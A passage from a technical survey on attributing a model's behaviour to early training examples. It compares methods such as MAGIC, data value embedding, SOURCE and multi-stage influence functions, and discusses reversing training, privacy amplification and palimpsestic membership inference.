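In the stream of targets 1, 0, 1, each step moves the weight halfway to the target, and the measured behaviour is the final weight. Then $u$ is 1 at the end, 0.5 before the last step and 0.25 before the middle one. The three gradients are −1, 0.5 and −0.75. Multiplying each by the learning rate of 0.5 and by the value of $u$ just after its step gives −0.125, 0.125 and −0.375. These are exactly the changes in the final weight from removing each occurrence on its own.

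One can also start from an occurrence and carry its effect forwards, which gives its influence on every query at once. This suits someone who wants to know the effects of a particular document, rather than which documents produced a given answer, for which the backward direction is better suited.

Exact unrolling is difficult because it requires so much storage. For a model with a billion weights, saving the weights and AdamW's two averages takes about 12 GB per step, or 1.2 million GB for 100,000 steps. Bae and colleagues reported in 2024 that, to their knowledge, nobody had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 parameters. For larger models, researchers had unrolled only the last pass over the data, which leaves out the early examples. HyDRA saves computation by treating the Hessian as zero. Estimated influence then never fades, so the early copy of the target-1 example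 would get a score of −0.5 instead of −0.125. Bae and colleagues found that good estimates require an accurate approximation of the Hessian.

### Rerunning training instead of storing it

*Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025) introduces REPLAY, an algorithm that calculates a metagradient, which is a gradient taken through the whole training run. REPLAY avoids most of the storage by keeping a few states at a time and rerunning parts of training to recompute the others. For a run of $T$ steps, it needs memory for about $\log T$ states and computation equal to $T+T\log T$ training steps. Engstrom and colleagues applied it to models with up to 2 billion parameters.

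MAGIC, the method that Ilyas and Engstrom built on it, takes the metagradient with respect to the weight of each example in the training loss. The algorithm goes backwards through the run. At each step, it loads the state and the batch, adds each example's contribution at that step to the example's total, and then updates $u$. The state includes Adam's averages, so MAGIC accounts for all three routes by which an occurrence affects later training under Adam. If an example occurs several times, MAGIC adds up the contributions, but one could also report them separately.

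The record therefore needs only the initial state, the batches in order and every random choice, as long as a rerun reproduces the original weights. Such a record is much smaller than an archive of every step.

MAGIC also requires training to be smooth in the data weights. If giving an example slightly more weight changes the query's loss by some amount, doubling the extra weight should roughly double the change. Many standard training procedures don't meet this condition, so Ilyas and Engstrom used modified ones. For instance, they put a small constant inside the square root in Adam's update to keep the metagradient from becoming too large. A developer who wants to use MAGIC therefore has to choose a suitable training procedure before training starts.

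They also suggest a workaround of training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the initial model. This often makes the rest of the run smooth enough, but it rules out attribution to the data in those first steps. In Pythia-410M, batches from the start of training had the highest estimated influence per unit of learning rate, so the workaround may exclude some of the examples most worth studying.

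### The linear datamodeling score

To check attribution scores, researchers usually remove random subsets of the data and retrain. Let $R_1,\dots,R_M$ be the removed subsets, $\tau(z,q)$ the estimated effect of removing example $z$, and $\bar f(q,D\setminus R_j)$ the behaviour of models trained without subset $R_j$, averaged over several runs. The linear datamodeling score for a query is

$$\mathrm{LDS}(q)=\rho\Big(\Big\{\sum_{z\in R_j}\tau(z,q)\Big\}_{j=1}^{M},\ \big\{\bar f(q,D\setminus R_j)\big\}_{j=1}^{M}\Big)$$

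where $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. Researchers then average over queries. A score of 1 means that the predictions put all the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they did no better than chance. The size of the predictions doesn't matter, so a method whose estimates are all ten times too large can still get a perfect score.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, removed half the data in most of their tests, and averaged over 5 to 100 retraining runs per subset. Ilyas and Engstrom removed between 1% and 20% and retrained with every random choice fixed. When Bae and colleagues removed single examples instead of large groups, correlations fell sharply for every method they tested.

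MAGIC scored much higher than earlier methods. For ResNet-9, an image classifier trained for 12 passes over 50,000 small images, its linear datamodeling score was 0.96 when 1% of the data was missing, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than random guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also close to the true losses in absolute terms. Its accuracy fell when more data was missing, as expected for a linear estimate.

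The Gemma model has two billion parameters, but the test was somewhat smaller in scale than that. The researchers used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. They differentiated only through fine-tuning on roughly 270,000 examples, and the recorded run did not include pretraining.

A method can get a high linear datamodeling score even if its estimates for early examples are poor. Suppose half the examples come early, and removing an early one typically has a tenth of the effect of removing a late one. A method that scored late examples perfectly and early ones as zero would still have a correlation of about 0.995 with the truth, because the late examples account for 100/101 of the variance between subsets. Ilyas and Engstrom drew their subsets at random from the whole dataset, so their results don't establish how accurate MAGIC is for early data. Testing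 that would require removing only early examples.

### Many queries from a few reruns

For one query on ResNet-9, MAGIC took 15 minutes on a single GPU, while the two baselines took 20 to 100 times as long. But MAGIC needs another backward pass through training for each further query, whereas the baselines need little extra computation.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic et al., 2026) reduces the number of passes by combining queries. Differentiation is linear, so a backward pass that starts from the sum of two query gradients returns the sum of the two queries' influence scores. If row $Y_q$ of a matrix $Y$ holds the influence of every training example on query $q$, one backward pass can measure any combination $z^\top Y$ of the rows. A forward pass then gives every query's overlap with that measurement, which is enough to project each row onto the measured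 directions.

Suppose three training examples have influences (2, −1, −1) on one query and (1, 1, −2) on another. A single pass on the sum of the two queries returns (3, 0, −3). Projecting either query's influences onto this vector gives (1.5, 0, −1.5), which has a correlation of 0.87 with the true influences in both cases. One pass gives a fair estimate for both queries because the same examples tend to matter for both. The estimate would be worse for queries that depend on different parts of the data.

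The paper offers two rules for choosing the combinations. MAGE is designed to reproduce the matrix $Y$ itself, so queries with large influence scores count for more. SPELL is designed to achieve a high linear datamodeling score, so it rescales the queries to count equally. Each outperformed other practical methods at its own objective, on a ResNet-9 and on a 92-million-parameter language model trained on simple stories. SPELL is safer for a mix of queries about old and new tasks if one group has much larger influence scores than the other. Neither rule makes the underlying metagradients more accurate for early examples.

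### A compressed gradient for every occurrence

Data value embedding does most of the computation before any query is made. For each occurrence, Wang and colleagues calculate the vector $v_s(z)$ introduced earlier, the part of its gradient that later training leaves in the weights. Computing that occurrence's influence on any query then takes a single dot product.

During training, the program uses random projections to compress the gradient of every example in every batch, then saves the result to disk. It doesn't need a separate backward pass for each example, because a layer's gradient is the outer product of the layer's inputs and the derivatives of the loss with respect to its outputs, and ordinary training already computes both.

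After training, the algorithm goes backwards from the last step. It keeps a running matrix $M$, which starts at zero. At each step it calculates the embeddings for the batch and then updates the matrix:

$$v_s(z_{si})=\frac{\eta_s}{B}\,(I-M_s)\,g_{si},\qquad M_{s-1}=M_s+\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_s(z_{si})\,g_{si}^{\top}$$

Substituting one equation into the other shows what the matrix contains. With the outer-product approximation of the Hessian,

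$$I-M_{s-1}=(I-M_s)(I-\eta_sH_s)$$

So $I-M_s$ is the product of all the later step Jacobians, and $M_s$ is the part of an example's initial effect that later training erases. For example, suppose a model has one weight and trains with a batch size of 1, a learning rate of 0.1 and a gradient of 1 at every step. Working backwards from the last step, the embeddings are 0.1, 0.09 and 0.081, and $M$ grows from 0 to 0.1, 0.19 and 0.271. An example followed by three such steps therefore keeps 72.9% of its initial effect.

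For Pythia-410M trained on 1% of the Pile, the data value embeddings took up 171 GB, and the vectors for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of the influence function, took up 170 GB. The backward recursion processed 667.5 examples a second and used at most 0.84 GB of graphics processor memory, while LoGRA processed 41.6 examples a second and used up to 63.6 GB. This comparison slightly favors data value embedding, because LoGRA has to recompute every gradient on the final model, whereas the recursion uses gradients saved during training. Saving them required 64.6 GB of processor memory. Once the vectors exist, both methods answer queries equally fast.

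Wang and colleagues reduce the computation further by treating the layers as independent. They also describe a parallel version that divides the training run at several checkpoints, calculates the embeddings for all the parts at the same time, and combines the results.

Compression can cause large relative errors for examples that later training has mostly overwritten. An example's embedding is its gradient minus the part that later training erased, which for these examples is nearly the whole gradient. If projection introduces an error of 1% of the original gradient but only 0.1% of the gradient survives, the error is ten times as large as the embedding. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no guarantee on the relative error, because an embedding can be zero. In their tests, the amount of compression affected their method's results less than it affected those of influence functions.

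### How accurate are the estimates for early examples?

Wang and colleagues tested the embeddings in the handwritten-digit experiment described earlier, where the influence function had failed. The embeddings' estimates had a high rank correlation with the measured effects, both when an image was removed from only the last of the three training passes and when it was removed from all of them. But less than one pass of training follows an occurrence in the last pass, so later training has little chance to overwrite its effect. Removing an image from every pass also removes its early occurrences, but the last one may account for most of the effect.

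*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* provides a harder test, with models trained by AdamW and individual occurrences of examples removed at points throughout the run. It compares the plain-gradient recursion of Wang and colleagues with AdamW-influence, which also carries AdamW's two running averages backwards. The main change is to perturb the example's gradient instead of the weights in the derivation, because under AdamW shifting the weights is no longer equivalent to leaving the example out of the batch. The table gives rank correlations between each method's estimates and the measured trajectory-specific effects.

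| Model and data | Learning rate | Plain-gradient recursion | AdamW-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.001 | 0.075 | 0.205 |
| Small network, handwritten digits | 0.00001 | 0.715 | 0.786 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.0001 | 0.372 | 0.734 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.00001 | 0.480 | 0.842 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.000006 | 0.156 | 0.276 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, instructions | 0.0000005 | 0.330 | 0.665 |

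Including the optimiser roughly doubles the correlation for the language models, but the correlation remains low for Llama at the highest learning rate. These runs started from pretrained models, where training is usually less sensitive to small changes than at initialisation.

The same researchers measured how accuracy depends on when an occurrence took place. In two small image classifiers, they ranked the examples within each batch and compared the ranking with the true one. The two rankings agreed almost perfectly for occurrences near the end of training, but agreed less for earlier ones at every learning rate they tried. The error in the estimated change to the weights also grew with the number of remaining steps. This is the most direct evidence on how well methods that follow individual steps handle early occurrences, and it is discouraging, though it comes only from small networks.

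A developer can at least find out which scores to distrust. The error at each step comes from treating the update as linear, and for weight $i$ it is roughly proportional to

$$\frac{\eta_t}{\hat v_{t,i}}\Big(\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}\;\|\hat\delta_t\|^2+(H_t\hat\delta_t)_i^2\Big)$$

where $\hat\delta_t$ is the estimated change in the weights due to the example and $\hat v_{t,i}$ is AdamW's average squared gradient. The researchers add up these errors after passing each through the later updates. The total requires no retraining, and its rank correlation with the true error across examples was between 0.83 and 0.89. It measures error in the weights, however, so it may exaggerate the problem for a query that doesn't depend on the affected directions.

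Their experiments on data selection also suggest how far ahead such estimates remain useful. At each step, they kept the candidate examples with the best predicted effect on validation loss a set number of steps later, called the horizon. For a small classifier, the best horizon they tried was 5 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. A longer horizon captures more of how later training changes an example's effect, but it also accumulates more error. These horizons are far shorter than a pretraining run, though they don't set a limit for accurate attribution, which is a different goal from useful selection.

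If the queries are known in advance, the program can calculate attributions during training without storing the gradients. Matlin and colleagues note that this adds little overhead when the target is fixed. In-run Shapley values do this by dividing each step's change in the target's loss among the examples in the batch. But like TracIn, this approach credits an example at the step when the model trains on it and doesn't subtract what later steps erase, so it doesn't estimate the effect of removing an early example.

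### When the stream goes on

Each embedding is specific to one final model, so all the old embeddings go out of date if training continues on new data. Rewriting 171 GB of vectors after each update would be impractical, but one can adjust the query instead and leave the stored vectors unchanged.

Let $v$ be an embedding calculated for the model at the end of segment $\ell$, and let $S_{\ell+1},\dots,S_L$ be the Jacobians of the later segments, each the product of the step Jacobians within its segment. The up-to-date embedding is $S_L\cdots S_{\ell+1}v$, so the influence on a query is

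$$\nabla_\theta f(q,\theta_T)^{\top}S_L\cdots S_{\ell+1}\,v=\big(S_{\ell+1}^{\top}\cdots S_L^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta f(q,\theta_T)\big)^{\top}v$$

The expression in brackets is the query gradient carried back to the end of segment $\ell$. Computing it takes one matrix multiplication per later segment, and the result applies to every embedding in segment $\ell$. The recursion already produces the necessary matrices, because $I-M$ is a segment's Jacobian once the recursion has gone through that segment. A 1,024 × 1,024 matrix takes up about 4 MB.

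In the stream 1, 0, 1, suppose the developer calculated scores after two steps, when the weight was 0.25. Removing the first example would have changed that weight by −0.25, and removing the second would have changed it by +0.25. The third step has a Jacobian of 0.5, so the query value of 1 becomes 0.5 when carried back through it. Multiplying the old scores by this value gives −0.125 and +0.125, which match the results of the backward pass over the whole stream.

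The same records can be used to estimate influence on any released version of a drifting model, starting from the query gradient for that version. But all segments must use the same random projection, and the approximation errors compound as the matrices are multiplied. Under AdamW, the segment Jacobian must also carry the optimizer's two running averages across the segment boundary, or part of the example's effect will be lost.

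### A few checkpoints

SOURCE, a method by Bae and colleagues, works without gradients saved during training. It divides the training run into segments and treats the learning rate, the Hessian and each example's gradient as constant within a segment, apart from independent random variation. The points where the dataset changes are natural boundaries between segments.

Let segment $\ell$ have $K_\ell$ steps, with average learning rate $\bar\eta_\ell$, Hessian $\bar H_\ell$ and example gradient $\bar g_\ell$. The Jacobian of the whole segment is then approximately

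$$\bar S_\ell=(I-\bar\eta_\ell\bar H_\ell)^{K_\ell}\approx\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell)$$

In a direction with curvature $\sigma$, this is the decay factor $e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}$ from before. One also needs the effect that examples have within their own segment. An example from a dataset of size $N$ appears in a random batch of size $B$ an average of $B/N$ times, so each step contributes $\bar\eta\,\bar g/N$ on average. Adding up what remains of these contributions at the end of the segment gives

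$$\bar r_\ell=\frac1N\sum_{j=0}^{K_\ell-1}\bar\eta_\ell(I-\bar\eta_\ell\bar H_\ell)^{j}\,\bar g_\ell\approx\frac1N\big(I-\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell K_\ell\bar H_\ell)\big)\bar H_\ell^{-1}\,\bar g_\ell$$

As in the earlier sum over steps, this approaches the influence function's $1/\sigma$ in steep directions but only $\bar\eta K$ in flat ones. With a single segment, SOURCE therefore gives almost the same result as an influence function with a damping term of $1/(\bar\eta K)$ added to the Hessian. Practitioners otherwise have to choose that term by hand.

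Now suppose the model trains on one dataset and then on another. For an example from the first, the estimate is

$$\tau(z,q)=\nabla_\theta f(q,\theta_T)^{\top}\exp(-\bar\eta_2K_2\bar H_2)\,\bar r_1$$

The second stage affects the result only through its learning rate, length and curvature. The table shows the result for three directions, with $\bar\eta K=10$ in both stages and a gradient of 1. The last column gives the ordinary influence function for the two datasets pooled, assuming they are the same size and the gradient is the same at the end. All values are in units of $1/N_1$, where $N_1$ is the size of the first dataset.

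| Direction | Curvature in stages 1 and 2 | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Pooled influence function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steep in both stages | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.99 | 0.013 | 1.00 |
| Steep only in stage 1 | 0.5, 0.01 | 1.99 | 1.80 | 1.96 |
| Flat in both stages | 0.01, 0.01 | 9.52 | 8.61 | 50.0 |

The pooled formula estimates the remaining influence roughly correctly for a direction that only the old task depends on, but overstates it 75-fold where the second stage has overwritten the first.

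Bae and colleagues approximate the Hessian with EK-FAC, which factorises each layer's curvature into two smaller matrices and then corrects its eigenvalues. They used six checkpoints, so SOURCE takes about six times as much compute as an influence function with the same approximation. Averaging the weights within each segment reduces that multiple to the number of segments. Because EK-FAC excludes negative curvature, SOURCE can't detect early influence that negative curvature amplified later in training.

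SOURCE also gives the same estimate whether an example occurred on the first or last day of a segment, because $\bar r_\ell$ averages over all positions. If the example was logged at step $s$, replacing $\bar r_\ell$ with $\frac{\eta_s}{B}\exp(-\bar\eta_\ell(T_\ell-s)\bar H_\ell)\,g_z$, where $T_\ell$ is the end of the segment, gives an estimate for that position under the same assumptions. This would suit single-pass training better, but it depends heavily on the curvature staying the same throughout the segment.

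SOURCE calculates a separate term for each segment. Reporting the terms individually avoids the cancellation between stages that Lee, Smith and colleagues warned about.

### A test with old data and new queries

Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE in the two-stage setting by removing only first-stage data, which avoids the weakness of removing examples from the whole dataset. They used RotatedMNIST, which contains handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30, 45 or 60 degrees, and PACS, which contains images in several visual styles. The first stage used all but one of the rotations or styles, and the second stage used the remaining one. The queries were test images from the second stage.

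SOURCE performed strongly on the linear datamodeling score when half the first-stage data was removed. Its scores from a single training run typically beat those of other methods averaged over ten runs. The researchers also took RotatedMNIST images that the model classified correctly, removed the first-stage examples that each method rated as the most positively influential, and retrained. Removing SOURCE's picks caused more misclassifications than removing those of the other methods, and its advantage was larger than in ordinary training on one dataset.

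These results are good evidence that early influence can be estimated from a few checkpoints. But the queries came from the new domain, so the experiment tested whether old digits still help the model classify new ones. It didn't test behaviour that the second stage had overwritten. The two stages were also closely related, so training on digits rotated by 15 degrees probably gave the network much that was still useful at 30. The largest model in the paper's experiments was GPT-2, with about 120 million parameters, which the researchers trained on a single dataset.

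### From fine-tuning back to pretraining

For most language models in use, outsiders don't have even a few intermediate checkpoints. Developers more often publish one checkpoint from the end of pretraining and one from the end of fine-tuning. *Multi-Stage Influence Function* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2020) extended the influence function to this case. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to language models in which fine-tuning changes all the weights.

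They model fine-tuning as minimising the new loss plus a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights, $\frac{\alpha}{2}\|\theta-\theta^{\text{pt}}\|^2$. The estimated influence of a pretraining text is then

$$\nabla_\theta f(q,\theta^{\text{ft}})^{\top}\,(H_{\text{ft}}+\alpha I)^{-1}\,H_{\text{pt}}^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(z,\theta^{\text{pt}})$$

Reading the formula from right to left, the pretraining Hessian gives the text's effect on the pretrained weights, and the fine-tuning Hessian determines how much of that effect persists. The text's gradient comes from the pretrained model, which helps when fine-tuning has replaced the output layer, so the fine-tuned model can no longer assign the text a probability.

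Differentiating the penalised minimum also produces a constant factor of $\alpha$, which the published formula omits without affecting rankings. With the factor included, the fraction that survives fine-tuning in a direction with curvature $\sigma$ is $\alpha/(\alpha+\sigma)$, the same shrinkage as in the two-stage ridge regression used to study unlearning. In SOURCE, the fraction is $e^{-\bar\eta K\sigma}$. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\bar\eta K=10$, the two fractions are 0.91 and 0.90 for a curvature of 0.01, but 0.17 and 0.007 for a curvature of 0.5. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such penalty and stays near the pretrained weights only because it stops early. The exponential is therefore probably more accurate in high-curvature directions, and the multi-stage formula may overestimate how much influence pretraining texts retain.

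Bao and colleagues report that their method beat the single-stage influence function at tracing facts to pretraining texts, and they applied it to dolly-v2-3b, an open model with about 3 billion parameters. Tracing a fact to a text that states it is a useful test of relevance, but the effect of removing that text from training could be quite different. To save computation, they consider only pretraining texts that resemble the query. This would miss any dissimilar text that affects the answer indirectly, for example by forming a feature that the model later used during fine-tuning.

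### What to log during continual training

The most useful record is a list of which examples the model used at each step, including every draw from a rehearsal buffer. This list needs little storage: at 8 bytes per identifier, a billion occurrences take up 8 GB. The log should also contain the learning rate, the other optimiser settings, the random seeds and the code version. The optimiser settings matter because *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* found that using the wrong update rule was the main avoidable source of error.

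Full checkpoints should include the optimiser's averages as well as the weights. A developer needs one at every change of dataset and, ideally, several between changes, because SOURCE assumes that curvature is roughly constant within each segment. A hundred full checkpoints of a billion-parameter model take about 1.2 TB. A rerun that starts from a nearby checkpoint also has less time to diverge from the original weights. Rounding differences between reruns were a small part of the total error in the AdamW experiments, but the sensitivity studies found periods in which even a tiny change alters many later predictions.

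A company like Bosch can't keep all its sensor data, which limits how it can estimate influence. MAGIC needs the original examples to rerun the training steps, and SOURCE needs them to calculate gradients at the checkpoints. Data value embedding needs only the compressed gradients, which the training program can save as each example arrives. Before deleting the examples, the company has to either save these gradients or calculate SOURCE's averages at the end of each segment. If the model influences its own data, the log should also record the probability of every action, for the reasons given in the discussion of bandits.

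The table compares the methods. "Largest model" refers to any reported test, which in most cases did not concern early examples.

| Method | Records needed | Cost | Largest model | Evidence on early examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact unrolling from stored states | Weights at every step and all batches | Storage grows with every step; one backward pass per query | 300,000 parameters (as of 2024) | Larger models covered only the last pass |
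| MAGIC | Initial state, all batches in order and all random choices | 3 to 5 times the cost of training per query | Gemma-2B, fine-tuned with LoRA | No separate test; the smoothness workaround excludes the first few hundred steps |
| MAGE and SPELL | Same as MAGIC | Fewer backward passes than queries, each with an added forward pass | 92 million parameters | No separate test |
| Data value embedding | A compressed gradient for every occurrence | 171 GB for Pythia-410M on 1% of the Pile; one dot product per query and example | Llama 3.2 1B | Accurate on digits for removal from the last of three passes or from all three |
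| AdamW-influence | Training log, gradients and AdamW's averages | Grows in proportion to the number of steps | Llama 3.2 1B | Accuracy declines for earlier occurrences in small image classifiers |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints (six in the tests) and the data for each segment | About six times an influence function | GPT-2, 120 million parameters | Strong results for first-stage data and second-stage queries on RotatedMNIST and PACS |
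| Multi-stage influence function | Checkpoints from the end of each stage and the data for both | Curvature estimates for both stages, plus gradients for preselected texts | dolly-v2-3b, 3 billion parameters | Traces facts to pretraining texts; not a test of removal |

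## What can be learned about early examples from the final model alone?

All the methods compared so far need records that the developer kept during training. Someone who downloads a finished model rarely has those records and may not know what the training data were. The final weights still contain some information about early examples, but how much of it someone can extract depends on what else they have.

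### Three levels of access

An investigator may have the final weights and the training data in their original order, the final weights and the data without the order, or only the final weights. The table shows why it matters which of these the investigator has, using three training runs that end at the same weight. In each run, a single weight moves halfway to the target of each example.

| Starting weight | Targets, in order | Final weight | Effect of the target-1 example on the final weight |
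|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| −1 | 0, 1 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0, 0.5 | 0.25 | No such example |

Nobody can tell from the final weight alone which of these runs took place. Someone who knows that the targets were a 1 and a 0 can rule out the last row, but the effect of the same example differs by a factor of three between the remaining two rows. Knowing the order of the examples would identify the run. In this case, so would knowing the starting weight, but developers usually draw the initial weights at random, and outsiders seldom know them. The unlearning methods that Yu and colleagues studied fail for a similar reason.

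*Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) defines a setting in which the investigator has the final model and the training set, but no checkpoints and no way to rerun the training algorithm. Wei and colleagues consider this setting typical of models on public platforms such as Hugging Face. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) describes harder cases, in which the investigator knows only the model's architecture or can only query it, as with the music generator Suno.

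### Running training backwards

With the ordered data, one can ask whether training destroyed the information about earlier weights at all. If the learning rate is small enough, a gradient step does not. The weights before a step satisfy $\theta_k=\theta_{k+1}+\eta\nabla L_k(\theta_k)$, where $L_k$ is the average loss on the batch. The unknown weights appear on both sides, so one starts with a guess and improves it repeatedly:

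$$\theta^{(j+1)}=\theta_{k+1}+\eta\,\nabla L_k\big(\theta^{(j)}\big)$$

Let $\lambda_{\max}$ be the largest absolute curvature of the batch loss in any direction. If $\eta\lambda_{\max}$ is below 1, each round multiplies the error in the guess by at most $\eta\lambda_{\max}$. So even if the loss isn't convex, the guesses converge, and no other weights could have led to $\theta_{k+1}$.

In the first row of the table, the last target was 0. Starting from 0.25, the guesses are 0.375, 0.4375, 0.469 and so on, approaching 0.5, the weight before that step. Undoing the step on the target-1 example in the same way gives the starting weight of 0. This recovers the whole run, and one can then apply the methods for recorded histories.

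In this toy model, the final weight can reveal the data. If the weight starts at 0 and every target is 0 or 1, the binary digits after the point in the final weight are the targets, most recent first. For the targets 1, 1, 0, the weight ends at 0.375, which is 0.011 in binary. Keeping only the first two of these digits loses the first target but preserves the other two.

Rounding has a similar effect in a real network. Later training shrinks differences between weights, so reversing it enlarges them, including any rounding errors. In a direction with $\eta\lambda=0.05$, an error grows about 28,000-fold over 200 backward steps. 32-bit floating-point numbers have a relative rounding error of about $6\times10^{-8}$, which at that rate would grow to the size of the weight after about 320 steps. In a nearly flat direction with $\eta\lambda=0.0005$, the same growth takes about 33,000 steps. The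 reconstruction therefore fails first in the directions where later training erased most of an early example's effect.

Large learning rates can destroy information even in exact arithmetic. If $\eta\lambda=1$, one step on a quadratic loss with curvature $\lambda$ reaches the minimum from any starting point, so the starting point can't be recovered. The small classifier described earlier doesn't meet the condition for inversion because its largest curvature ended near $2/\eta$, so a training step may have taken different weights to the same values.

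Momentum removes the need for a small learning rate. Maclaurin, Duvenaud and Adams (2015), in *Gradient-based Hyperparameter Optimization through Reversible Learning*, reversed training with momentum to compute gradients with respect to settings such as the learning rate. In the notation used earlier, where $m$ is the running average of the gradients, the reversed step is

$$\theta_k=\theta_{k+1}+\eta\,m_{k+1},\qquad m_k=\frac{m_{k+1}-(1-\beta)\,\nabla L_k(\theta_k)}{\beta}$$

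$m_{k+1}$ gives the exact distance the weights last moved, so it doesn't have to be guessed. In practice, the procedure "fails utterly", as Maclaurin and colleagues put it, because each backward step divides by $\beta$ and magnifies the rounding errors. They solved this by saving the digits that each multiplication by $\beta$ discards during training. With $\beta=0.9$, this takes about 0.15 bits per weight per step, a 200th of the memory needed to store every state. For a billion weights, that is still about 19 MB per step.

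Someone who has only a finished model can't use this solution, because nobody saved the missing digits. Published models also rarely include the final value of $m$. Even recovering the run would not be enough to attribute behaviour reliably over its full length. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues calculated influence scores through the entire training of an 86-million-parameter model, the linear datamodeling score was only 0.17 to 0.22, even after they limited gradient size to prevent numerical overflow. They got much better results over short windows.

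### How added noise hides early examples

Some developers add noise to gradients so that nobody can tell from the model whether it trained on a particular person's data. *Privacy Amplification by Iteration* (Feldman, Mironov and colleagues, 2018) proved that, under certain conditions, this noise protects early examples more than late ones.

They consider a single pass over $n$ examples, one per step, with fresh Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ added to every gradient. The loss on each example must be convex, with gradients no larger than $G$ and curvature no larger than $\lambda_{\max}$, and the learning rate must be at most $2/\lambda_{\max}$. The developer releases only the final weights. Now compare two datasets that differ only in the example at position $t$. Then

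$$D_\alpha\le\frac{\alpha}{n+1-t}\cdot\frac{2G^2}{\sigma^2}$$

where $D_\alpha$ is the Rényi divergence of order $\alpha$, a measure of how easily one can distinguish the final models that the two datasets produce. With 1,000 examples, the limit for the first is a thousandth of the limit for the last. The order of the data can be public, so the result holds even at the highest of the three levels of access.

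Changing one example shifts the weights by at most $2\eta G$. Under these conditions, later steps can't increase that shift, but their noise accumulates. After $m$ noisy steps, the noise can reach a standard deviation of $\eta\sigma\sqrt m$, so in the worst case, where later steps don't reduce the shift, it is at most $2G/(\sigma\sqrt m)$ standard deviations. Suppose $G=\sigma$. The best possible test could then identify which of two datasets produced the model 84% of the time if they differ in the last example, but only 54% of the time if another 99 examples follow the one that differs.

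In this worst case, the early example's removal effect on the weights persists in full, but the noise leaves almost no detectable trace of it. If the loss is strongly convex, later steps also shrink this effect, and *Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) shows that the protection then improves exponentially faster. *Privacy Amplification via Iteration for Shuffled and Online PNSGD* (Sordello, Bu and Dong, 2021) extends the analysis to data that arrive online and gives a schedule for reducing the noise as more data come in, while keeping the total privacy loss under control.

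The guarantee depends on releasing the last weights rather than an average over training. *Private Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2020) gives a counterexample in which the weights keep their starting value, apart from noise, for $k$ steps and then reset to zero. The last weights then contain no information about the starting value. But the average includes it $k$ times, and for some values of $k$ the noise is too small to hide it.

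How much the final weights reveal also depends on whether the loss is convex. *It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss whose gradients store a summary of all earlier steps in the next weights, much as the binary digits did in the toy model. The final weights then leak as much information as the whole sequence of weights, so no general theorem can guarantee that withholding the earlier weights gives extra protection in non-convex training. This loss is artificial, though. According to Annamalai, studies of ordinary losses have mostly found that the final model leaks less than the theory permits, except when every training step uses all the data.

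Neither result settles how detectable an early example is in a typical language model, because the loss isn't convex and developers usually add no noise to the gradients. Detectability therefore has to be tested experimentally.

### A trace of the training order

Someone who has the training data and knows its order can look for a general trace of early and late training in the probability the final model assigns to each text. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, used such a trace to test whether one model was derived from another. They expected a model to assign slightly higher probability to texts from later in its training than to earlier ones. A palimpsest is a parchment that someone has scraped and written over, leaving faint marks of the earlier text.

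Suppose a developer suspects that a chatbot is a fine-tuned copy of her model. She takes a random sample of texts $x_i$ from her training data, each used at step $t_i$, and computes

$$\phi=\rho\Big(\big\{\log P(x_i)-\log P_{\text{ref}}(x_i)\big\}_{i=1}^{n},\ \{t_i\}_{i=1}^{n}\Big)$$

where $P$ is the suspect model's probability, $P_{\text{ref}}$ is that of an independent reference model, and $\rho$ is the Spearman rank correlation. Subtracting the reference removes much of the variation between easy and difficult texts, which cuts the number of queries needed by about a factor of ten. If the developer shuffled her data at random and the suspect model is independent of her training run, the true correlation is zero. This makes it possible to calculate an exact p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high arising by chance.

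Kuditipudi and colleagues tested 41 fine-tuned derivatives of Pythia and OLMo models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was at most about $10^{-8}$ in all but six cases. The Pythia derivatives that were hardest to detect were small, and three of them had become much worse at predicting the original training data.

The trace also survived a lot of further training. In one test on Pythia, the order of texts from the first 70,000 steps was still detectable another 70,000 steps later, with a p-value of about $10^{-66}$. For an OLMo model with 7 billion parameters, the order of the first pass over the data was still detectable after training on 544 billion more tokens in a different order. One public Pythia model also appears to have been mislabelled. It was supposed to have trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates, but the test found no trace of that data order and a very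 clear trace of the order of the original Pile.

These tiny p-values come from small effects measured on many texts, so the test can establish with near certainty that a model came from a particular training run but provide almost no information about any one document. The correlations for the base models were typically between 0.001 and 0.1. With a correlation of 0.02 and 100,000 texts, the result is 6.3 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about $10^{-10}$. But using the same scores to guess which of two texts came first would give the right answer only about 50.7% of the time, assuming the scores are roughly normally distributed.

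The correlation also doesn't measure how much early examples matter. It compares texts at different positions with each other, not with the same texts in a model that never trained on them. Under the learning-rate schedule of $1/k$, every target contributes equally to the final weight, so the weight would hold no trace of order even though every example had an effect.

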